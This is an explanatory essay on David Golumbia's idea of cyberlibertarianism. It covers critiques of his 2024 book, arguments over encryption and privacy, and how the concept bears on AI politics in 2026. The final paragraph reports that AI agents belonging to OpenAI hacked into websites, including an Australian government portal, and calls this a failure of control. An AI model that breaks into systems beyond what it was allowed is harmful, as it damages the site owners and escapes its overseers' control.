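He also called cyberlibertarianism "syncretic", meaning that it mixes left and right in a way he associated with fascist movements that claim to be beyond both. He called it "inchoate" because its leading figures often don't show their politics openly. In the last part of the book, "Cyberfascism", he traced a line from anarcho-capitalism, the stateless capitalism that Rothbard advocated, through social media and WikiLeaks to the alt-right and the neoreactionaries, who reject democracy outright. His best evidence for a connection is Tim May, who wrote the "Crypto Anarchist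 Manifesto" and combined hostility to the state with open bigotry against Black people, Jews and Latinos. But one man's views cannot establish that the ideas lead to the far right, and most people who use encryption have never heard of May.

Golumbia said more about remedies than he had in 2013. He argued that a democracy can regulate a technology heavily, license it, or abolish it. For example, a legislature could limit the uses of facial recognition, require a licence for it as it does for doctors, or ban it. He thought cyberlibertarian talk had made people forget that these choices exist. He did not call for banning every technology, and he accepted that personal computers were in some ways compatible with egalitarian goals.

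The book gives a chapter to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Golumbia treated resistance to reforming or repealing it as a form of cyberlibertarianism. But Section 230 is a democratic statute passed by Congress, so defending it does not by itself fit his narrow definition. He could answer that the statute keeps these disputes out of the courts, which he counted among the ways a democracy controls technology.

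### Encryption and the meaning of "privacy"

The demand for encryption that no warrant can open is the clearest test of his argument. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. In end-to-end encryption, the keys stay on the users' devices. A telephone company can tap a line under a court order, but a messaging company that never holds the keys cannot hand over readable messages.

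Golumbia started from what "privacy" has meant in law. A judge weighs a person's interest in being left alone against the reasons for a search, and sometimes allows the search. He wrote that in democracies privacy had rarely, if ever, meant that officials should be unable to carry out a proper warrant. Unbreakable encryption prevents the search even when a judge has allowed it. He concluded that advocates who call this privacy are asking for something new and owe the public an argument for it. He accepted that they might be right, but objected that they treated the question as settled.

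They do have arguments, including one about security. If a company keeps spare keys for the police, a thief or a foreign intelligence service can steal them and read everyone's messages, not only suspects'. Schneier (2016), in *More on the Going Dark Debate*, added that widespread encryption would have helped prevent some of the attacks of the previous decade, a benefit he said US intelligence officials had ignored.

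*The Revolution Will Be Encrypted* (2023) makes a left-wing case for encryption, arguing that it protects people's ability to communicate "without authorities listening". This limits how far a state can repress a movement and frees people from the habit of policing themselves. The argument depends on collective action and has nothing to do with free markets. Golumbia could reply that the same tool protects companies from investigators, but he could not fairly say that its left-wing users took their reasons from Rothbard.

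*Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, a 2026 conference paper, makes the kind of constitutional argument Golumbia had looked for and not found. It argues that a democratic state can drift from its formal privacy commitments, and that the usual corrections come late and agencies can easily bypass them by buying data commercially. It adds that privacy technology can help restore the balance because people adopt software faster than governments change course.

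A warrant lets the police search a house but does not guarantee that they will find anything. People have always been free to burn their letters or talk in an empty field, and a defender of encryption can argue that it extends this freedom to the telephone. Golumbia's supporters can reply that few people burned their letters, while messaging services now encrypt the conversations of billions of people by default. Both positions are reasonable, which supports his view that the matter needs a proper political debate but weakens his suggestion that encryption advocates' idea of privacy has no precedent.

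The debate he wanted was already under way, though often in loaded language. Just Security's *Encryption Originalism* reports that after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, the FBI's director devoted nearly a quarter of his prepared remarks to the Senate Judiciary Committee to strong encryption. It calls the older official label, "warrant-proof encryption", tendentious. In 2024 the president of Signal, an encrypted messaging service, described a motion by Nevada's attorney general to stop Meta from offering end-to-end encryption to minors in the state. The court rejected the motion, though the case continued.

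Someone can oppose such a motion without denying that the court may hear it. Likewise, a group that persuades a legislature to protect strong encryption has used democratic oversight rather than escaped it. So under Golumbia's narrow definition, demanding strong encryption is cyberlibertarian only when the person also says that no legislature has the right to decide. Some cypherpunks say that, but many Signal users presumably don't.

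Golumbia weakened his own case by claiming much more than he needed. The reviewer Patrick Anderson quotes him as writing that every government "must have the power to surveil all telecommunications" of its citizens. A person can accept warrants against suspects and still not want the state to have the power to listen to everyone. The Society Pages' *Good Encryption Doesn't Make Good Government* (2015) comes close to his better point without making that claim. It says that activists who equate encryption with privacy mistake a "temporary defensive tactic" for a long-term strategy against spying by companies and governments.

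### Anderson's case against the book

Anderson, a scholar of the cypherpunks, made the most detailed attack on the book in *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism* (Logos, 2025). He has a stake in the dispute, because the book criticises scholarship on the cypherpunks, including one of his articles. He admired Golumbia's wish to defend democracy from fascism and called Golumbia's 2009 book compelling, but he thought *Cyberlibertarianism* "should not be taken seriously".

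Anderson complained that Golumbia never defines "democracy", although the whole argument sets it against cyberlibertarianism, and that he uses "left-wing" and "right-wing" to mean little more than good and bad. The first complaint is fair if Anderson wanted a formal definition, but Golumbia did say which institutions he had in mind: legislatures, regulators and courts that can control technology. He also explained what he meant by left and right. In the 2024 book he treated equality as the defining principle of the left, which is a conventional view. In 2016, however, he had written that right-wing politics "identifies with power" while left-wing politics tries to limit it. Conservatives would not accept that description, and it supports Anderson's complaint that the terms amount to good and bad.

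Anderson also objected to the book's grouping of Google, Facebook and Peter Thiel with the American Civil Liberties Union, the Internet Archive, Edward Snowden and Richard Stallman. Shoshana Zuboff, in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, criticised both the companies that profit from surveillance and the activists who rely on technical fixes, but she did not treat them as one phenomenon. Golumbia had made similar distinctions in 2009. The distinction matters in practice because a law that restrains Google's use of personal data may need the support of activists whom Golumbia grouped with Google.

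Anderson objected most to the word "inchoate", arguing that if cyberlibertarians hide their politics, a critic has no reason to study what they say. He counted about forty pages on Snowden in which Golumbia cited nothing Snowden wrote. Golumbia faulted Snowden for criticising the government but not powerful defence contractors, though Snowden's memoir, *Permanent Record*, has a chapter criticising contractors. Anderson also saw a double standard in Golumbia's use of "syncretic". Golumbia praised Democrats and Republicans for cooperating on laws he supported, but used the word when the journalist Glenn Greenwald praised a left-wing Democrat for seeking an alliance with Ron Paul against renewing the Patriot Act, a surveillance law.

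Golumbia also said that digital activists want everything private one day and everything open the next, and see no conflict. Anderson (2020) had already described a principle that removes much of the conflict, and it is the title of his article, *Privacy for the weak, transparency for the powerful*. The principle doesn't settle every case, since an official is powerful at work and an ordinary patient at the doctor's, but it is an answer to Golumbia's claim. According to Anderson, Golumbia's book cites the article and gets it backwards.

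### Checking one of the disputed sources

Anderson said he checked dozens of the book's citations and found problems with almost all of them. He said, for example, that Golumbia confused two surveillance lawsuits, *Hepting v. AT&T* and *Jewel v. National Security Agency*, and attributed to an appeals court a ruling in *Hepting* that it never made. *United States v. Moalin* is easy to check because the ruling and the article Golumbia cited are both public.

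In February 2013 a jury convicted Basaaly Moalin and three other Somali immigrants in California of sending, or conspiring to send, money to the terrorist group al-Shabaab. That June, Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had been collecting the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk, and Moalin's were among them. Golumbia used the case to argue that the programme had done no harm. In the passage Anderson quotes, Golumbia says the court found the men's communications "were not used this way", and that illegally procured intelligence "would have been inadmissible".

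In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that the bulk collection broke the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and may have violated the Constitution. It upheld the convictions because the government had not needed the phone records to justify its wiretap, so the records had not tainted the trial evidence. Golumbia was right about that much. The finding that the records were not needed was also embarrassing for the programme's defenders, since the FBI's deputy director had told Congress that the bureau could not have reopened its investigation without the agency's tip.

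Golumbia was wrong about admissibility, at least for the bulk phone records whose collection Snowden revealed. In the article Golumbia cited, *Metadata Collection Violated FISA, Ninth Circuit Rules*, Hanna (2020) explains that the Act requires courts to exclude evidence from unlawful wiretaps but provides no such remedy for unlawfully collected phone records, so his statement would be true only of the recorded calls. More seriously, he used the case to play down what Snowden had exposed, even though the court had ruled the programme illegal. Anderson's criticism holds here, but one confirmed error doesn't show how common such errors are in a book of more than 400 pages.

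### Whether anything could count against the concept

Golumbia's concept cannot be tested if it is used in a way that lets every possible answer confirm it. Professing libertarian views supports his account, but denying them may be taken as a sign that a person's libertarianism is inchoate, and working with socialists as a sign that it is syncretic. The 2013 image of Russian dolls had the same weakness.

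Alexander Galloway's sympathetic review, *The Uses of Disorder*, inadvertently supplies another example. Galloway reports that Golumbia, exasperated by readers who accepted his evidence but rejected his conclusion, made their resistance part of his argument. On this view, digital culture allows people to go on loving Gmail even though they know Google is harmful. That surely happens, but a reader may also accept the evidence and reject the conclusion because it doesn't follow, and Golumbia needed a way to tell the two kinds of reader apart.

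His text contains the start of an answer. He conceded that the word "cyberlibertarianism" can mislead, and wrote that it would be wrong to see the many people online who attack artists for defending their copyright as part of a "nefarious plot". He was concerned with the effect of their arguments, which he thought pushed labour conditions, public education and the regulation of business out of the conversation. A researcher could test this claim by comparing debates in which "internet freedom" became the main slogan with similar debates in which it did not, to see whether the resulting laws were weaker. Golumbia didn't do this, and an argument about effects gives him no grounds for saying what Snowden secretly believes.

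The narrow definition can also be tested by asking an organisation which laws on digital technology it would accept. Publishers Weekly, in a mixed review, repeated Golumbia's observation that the EFF often attacks regulation as a form of government surveillance but stays silent about companies that make money from users' data. This is relevant evidence, which the EFF could rebut by pointing to consumer privacy laws it has supported. Golumbia's remark that an EFF privacy campaign "aligned precisely with Apple's marketing strategy" is much weaker evidence, because the two would also have aligned if Apple had noticed that privacy sells. The reviewer called such evidence circumstantial but blamed this less on Golumbia than on the difficulty of tracing dark money.

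Galloway was more impressed by the evidence. He thought Golumbia had assembled "a mountain" of it, person by person, and that a list of real socialists among the pioneers of digital culture would be very short. Apart from the book's near silence on AI, he found little missing. But he admitted that some of the details made him flinch, because he was interested in open source software himself. He also noticed that many of the book's targets are ordinary liberals. To count them as right-wing, Golumbia has to use "liberal" in the older sense of a believer in individual liberty, private property and markets. Galloway accepted this, but he sometimes had to retrace every step of the argument, which he found harder to do for the writer Cory Doctorow or the researcher danah boyd than for Musk or Thiel.

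He also suggested a version of the criticism that does not assume anyone has hidden beliefs. He thinks the mistake is choosing a technology for its structure rather than its political results, and so preferring whatever is open, distributed and horizontal. Privacy requires some things to be closed, and a centralised service can be cheaper to run. Galloway calls it a myth that the internet's basic protocols have no central authority, because international bodies set the standards and a large share of the internet runs on Amazon's servers. Socialists can make this mistake as easily as libertarians, and anyone can check for it by asking what a campaigner would give up if an open system served Amazon best.

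## What Golumbia said about AI, and how far the concept applies to it

Golumbia wrote little about how cyberlibertarianism applies to AI. Galloway guessed that he left serious discussion of AI out of the 2024 book because such a large subject would have made an already long book much longer.

Golumbia wrote about AI in shorter pieces. By April 2019 he had published "The Great White Robot God: Artificial General Intelligence and White Supremacy". His essay "ChatGPT Should Not Exist" dates from December 2022, according to the notes to *The Problem With Cyberlibertarianism w/ Chris Gilliard*, a Tech Won't Save Us podcast episode about his last book. The essay's title condemns a single product, but we can't tell from the title alone whether he connected that judgment with cyberlibertarianism. The case for applying the concept to AI therefore rests on the 2019 essay and on other people's use of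 his ideas.

### "The Great White Robot God"

The host of the podcast Parallax Views (2019) interviewed Golumbia about the essay and summarised his argument in the episode notes, mostly in the host's own words. The argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical or intended AI system that would match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks.

Golumbia got the idea for the essay from the New Atheists, a group of writers who attack religion in the name of science. He thought that Richard Dawkins and especially Sam Harris had become involved in anti-Muslim rhetoric and in arguments about race and IQ, which typically attribute gaps in average test scores between racial groups to inborn differences. He saw a related attitude in Silicon Valley and in the alt-right, a loose far-right movement that includes many white nationalists. In his view, both treated rationality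 almost as a religion and looked down on emotion.

Golumbia called the popular conception of AI "philosophically incoherent". In the notes, this appears alongside his long-standing objection to the computational model of the mind, which he knew from the work of philosophers such as Hilary Putnam. If thinking is not computation, then the idea of a machine that thinks by computing is confused. But to show that the idea is incoherent, he needed to show that it contradicts itself, which is much harder than showing that nobody has proved it.

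Bender (2026) makes the related claim that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The researchers who proposed the field's founding workshop of 1956 used the term for work on programming languages, neural networks, self-improving machines and more. They linked these with the "conjecture" that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. This is close to what Golumbia called computationalism, and Bender points out that calling it a conjecture spared them from having to support it. Still, a name can cover very different techniques that share a coherent goal, as "medicine" covers surgery and vaccines.

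According to the notes, Golumbia also thought that AGI "seems to coalesce with the race/IQ discourse". The most likely connection is that both involve ranking minds. Someone who thinks one race is innately cleverer than another and someone who thinks a machine will be cleverer than any person may both be treating intelligence as a single quantity. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models, says the concept of AGI itself treats intelligence as "measurable along a common scale".

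The concept of AGI does not depend on that assumption, however. A company can define AGI by a list of tasks, and a system that did them all would qualify even if the abilities involved had nothing in common. Ranking a machine above people, as we can rank chess programs above every grandmaster, also implies nothing about how races or other groups of people compare.

Golumbia's claim has better support in studies of how people picture AI. Cave and Dihal, whose work is summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, argue that white European and North American culture imagines intelligent machines as white because it associates intelligence, professional work and power with white people. In March 2019, Ali's *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* tied fears of an AI catastrophe to anxieties about the future of whiteness.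 Such work can show that racial ideas influence stories about AI, but not that people expect AGI because of those ideas. A survey could test this by checking whether researchers who expect AGI soon are more likely than their colleagues to accept hereditary explanations of racial gaps.

Golumbia's most pointed claim was about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI and is associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Golumbia argued that Yudkowsky's thinking, like that of much of Silicon Valley, fits with the alt-right's, even though, according to the notes, Yudkowsky "steadfastly distances himself from the alt right".

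Shared vocabulary is poor evidence for this. A neurologist assessing a brain injury and a white nationalist may both talk about IQ, and people of every party praise rationality. Golumbia's case would be stronger if he had shown that Yudkowsky's arguments lead to conclusions the alt-right also wants, or that Yudkowsky's readers moved to the alt-right more often than similar readers of other writers did. Yudkowsky's denial cannot settle a claim about his influence, but it counts against any claim about what he believes.

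The truth of a prediction also doesn't depend on its politics. Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017) mocked an article that had sorted futurists into camps and dismissed most of them partly because many were white men who had never been oppressed. It complained that the article contained almost nothing about the future. Golumbia's argument is less crude, because he criticised ideas as well as the people who held them. But somebody might still build AGI even if everyone who expected it had terrible politics.

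The charge of incoherence comes from Golumbia's 2009 book on computationalism. The argument about race and IQ is also closer to that book, because it objects to reducing people to a number. Only the claim about Yudkowsky resembles Golumbia's work on cyberlibertarianism, where he had often argued that people advance a politics they reject. None of these arguments depends on whether democratic governments may regulate AI, the central question in his narrow definition of cyberlibertarianism. The essay therefore seems to continue the 2009 book more than it anticipates the 2024 one.

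### Data treated as free

Galloway connected cyberlibertarianism to AI, which the book had not done. He thinks current AI is "inherently cyberlibertarian" because it needs enormous stocks of "putatively free data", unrestricted by copyright or ownership. He objects that companies take existing work to train generative AI under fair use, which allows some uses of copyrighted material without permission, and he calls this corporate theft of common resources.

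Galloway compares it to what Marx called primitive accumulation, the seizures of land and other wealth that gave capitalism its start. He also reverses Richard Stallman's slogan that free software is free as in "free speech", not "free beer", saying that companies invoke free speech and end up with free beer.

This is a natural extension of Golumbia's complaints about Wikipedia's unpaid volunteers and about copyright disputes presented as disputes about freedom. A programmer may have published code because they believed information should be free, but a company that trains a commercial product on that code still gets the revenue.

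But "inherently" is too strong. A developer can buy licences or train on works whose copyright has expired, and the technology would work the same way, though perhaps less well. Fair use is also part of US copyright law, so a company that relies on it in court is submitting to a democratic institution. The company would meet Golumbia's narrow definition only if it said no court or legislature should decide the matter. Galloway does identify a strong financial motive for companies to say this.

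Galloway's other connection is looser. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. He compares this to cyberlibertarian politics, which he thinks promises disorder and delivers a new kind of order. The analogy is clever, but using randomness doesn't indicate a political position, since pollsters and drug trials use it too.

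### Who wants governments to control AI

On 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump seemed to fit Golumbia's narrow definition almost exactly when he spoke about AI, which he calls "super intelligence" or SI. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI".

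News reports differ on the wording. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports, also has "robust regulation", while the same sentence in Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "globalist regulation". The difference matters because a president who opposes any robust regulation is rejecting strong laws at home as well as abroad, while one who opposes only "globalist" regulation is rejecting international rules, and may be doing so to protect his own government's power to decide.

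Even with "robust", the statement fits the definition imperfectly. Trump also said that AI had "some bad elements" and that governments had to manage them carefully. In the excerpts, as IANS noted, he named no law or rule that he meant to withdraw. He was also speaking as the head of an elected government. Barlow had told governments that they had no authority over cyberspace, whereas Trump used that authority to announce a policy, which a later president can reverse. The definition covers him if he thinks no democratic government should ever control AI. If he only thinks the drawbacks of strong rules would be too great now, he is making an ordinary policy argument.

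His own administration was controlling part of the industry at the time. Business Standard reports that the Commerce Department had just issued a rule requiring data-centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to obtain a US licence before supplying customers there with advanced American AI chips. The aim was to keep China from using those chips from abroad, and some members of Congress wanted even stricter export controls. People who support such a rule clearly believe government can and should control the technology. Golumbia once suggested that cyberlibertarians accept regulation when it helps large companies, but this rule restricts what Nvidia and other American chipmakers can sell.

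Even accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, would not meet Golumbia's narrow definition just by spending money on elections. A campaign to elect friendly legislators accepts that legislators have the power to regulate, even if its backers hope they won't use it. Golumbia's complaint about companies buying influence would apply to the accelerationists' super-PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. In *Failing the Future*, an essay from the spring of 2026, Leicht describes accelerationists as losing ground in Washington. Their super-PACs were supposed to frighten politicians and instead produced "an air of anti-tech defiance".

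The concept fits Yudkowsky worst of all. Brennan explains in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that Yudkowsky thinks nobody yet knows how to build an AGI that would not wipe out humanity, and wants an indefinite pause in AI research. He has supported the idea of a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that go on developing AI, even nuclear powers. Golumbia held that a democracy may abolish a technology, and Yudkowsky wants states to do roughly that. Yudkowsky's thought may have something in common with the alt-right, but he does not believe that technology should be beyond the reach of the state.

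### TESCREAL and the problem of grouping opponents

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have proposed another way to group people in AI, under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are beliefs about enhancing human beings, settling space and creating superhuman minds. Rationalism is a community that tries to reason better, effective altruism is a community that tries to do the most good, and longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

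Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century, and that the racism and other prejudices of that tradition remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They also say that people building AGI use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They want researchers to work instead on systems with defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible, and this is sensible advice whether or not they are right about eugenics.

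Their argument resembles Golumbia's 2019 essay in connecting AGI with a history of ranking people, but it is broader and isn't a reliable guide to his views. The Parallax Views notes, for example, do not mention longtermism.

Brennan objects that the term TESCREAL groups together people who oppose each other. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, while the investor Marc Andreessen believes AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it have blood on their hands. Brennan accepts that the two share several assumptions, including that human minds aren't unique and that AI will strongly shape the future. A medieval peasant would likewise notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common, such as a belief in choosing leaders by voting. But people can share the premises of a debate and still reach different conclusions. Brennan says that Torres often treats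 anyone who holds one TESCREAL belief as holding them all.

Globaia's guide to the paper partly defends it by saying that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that the paper is about the ideologies driving the race to build AGI. Differences between individuals therefore don't undermine the claim about where the goal of building AGI came from, but they do mean that we can't infer from the label what any particular person wants governments to do.

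For example, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's web page for the paper, lists a "$665 million TESCREAL donation" to the Future of Life Institute and quotes a news report describing the institute as "pushing for strict safety rules" on AI. Golumbia's narrow definition distinguishes such an organisation from someone who wants no rules, but the TESCREAL label does not. His broader uses of "cyberlibertarianism" would not distinguish them either, because they too group people by shared assumptions and rhetoric.

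Agreement on policy can be just as misleading about ideology. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which puts Torres close to Yudkowsky. Pirate Wires' commentary *Robots are Racist* attacks both Yudkowsky and Gebru as enemies of AI. Gebru and Yudkowsky agree on slowing AI down but disagree about whether AGI deserves so much attention.

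### What the AI results of 2026 change

By late 2026 even committed opponents of computationalism conceded that AI can do a great deal. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that language models can reason, compose, translate and summarise, and that in many practical settings nobody can tell their work from a competent person's. It still denies that computation alone can produce AGI, which it defines as the full replication of human intelligence in every domain of life, because consciousness may have physical effects that no computation can reproduce. But it argues only that such effects are "at least possible", which is not enough to conclude that AGI by computation is impossible.

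These abilities count against Golumbia's charge of incoherence if he meant that a general-purpose intelligent machine makes no sense. People now use one system for many kinds of intellectual work, and they can test how general it is by trying it on other tasks. He had also dismissed the Singularity, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of runaway machine intelligence, as crankery. The forecast may still be wrong, but progress since 2019 has made that description much harder to defend.

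His deeper objection, to the idea that the mind is a computer, still stands. Good results cannot prove that idea, because a machine could match human work by a process quite unlike human thought, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Nor are they evidence about race and IQ. *AI as Social Technology* traces current hopes for AGI to myths at least twenty years older than language models. That history is the same whatever AI systems achieve in 2026, but it can't be used to predict what the next system will be able to do.

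According to Hürriyet Daily News, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked into websites during the year, including an Australian government portal, and other laboratories then reported similar incidents. These failures of control make Yudkowsky's warnings about uncontrolled AI less speculative, but they have no bearing on whether his thought helps the alt-right. A court that has no power over a piece of software can fine the company that runs it, so Golumbia's answer to the claim that law cannot govern AI still holds, though the incidents may make that claim more tempting.
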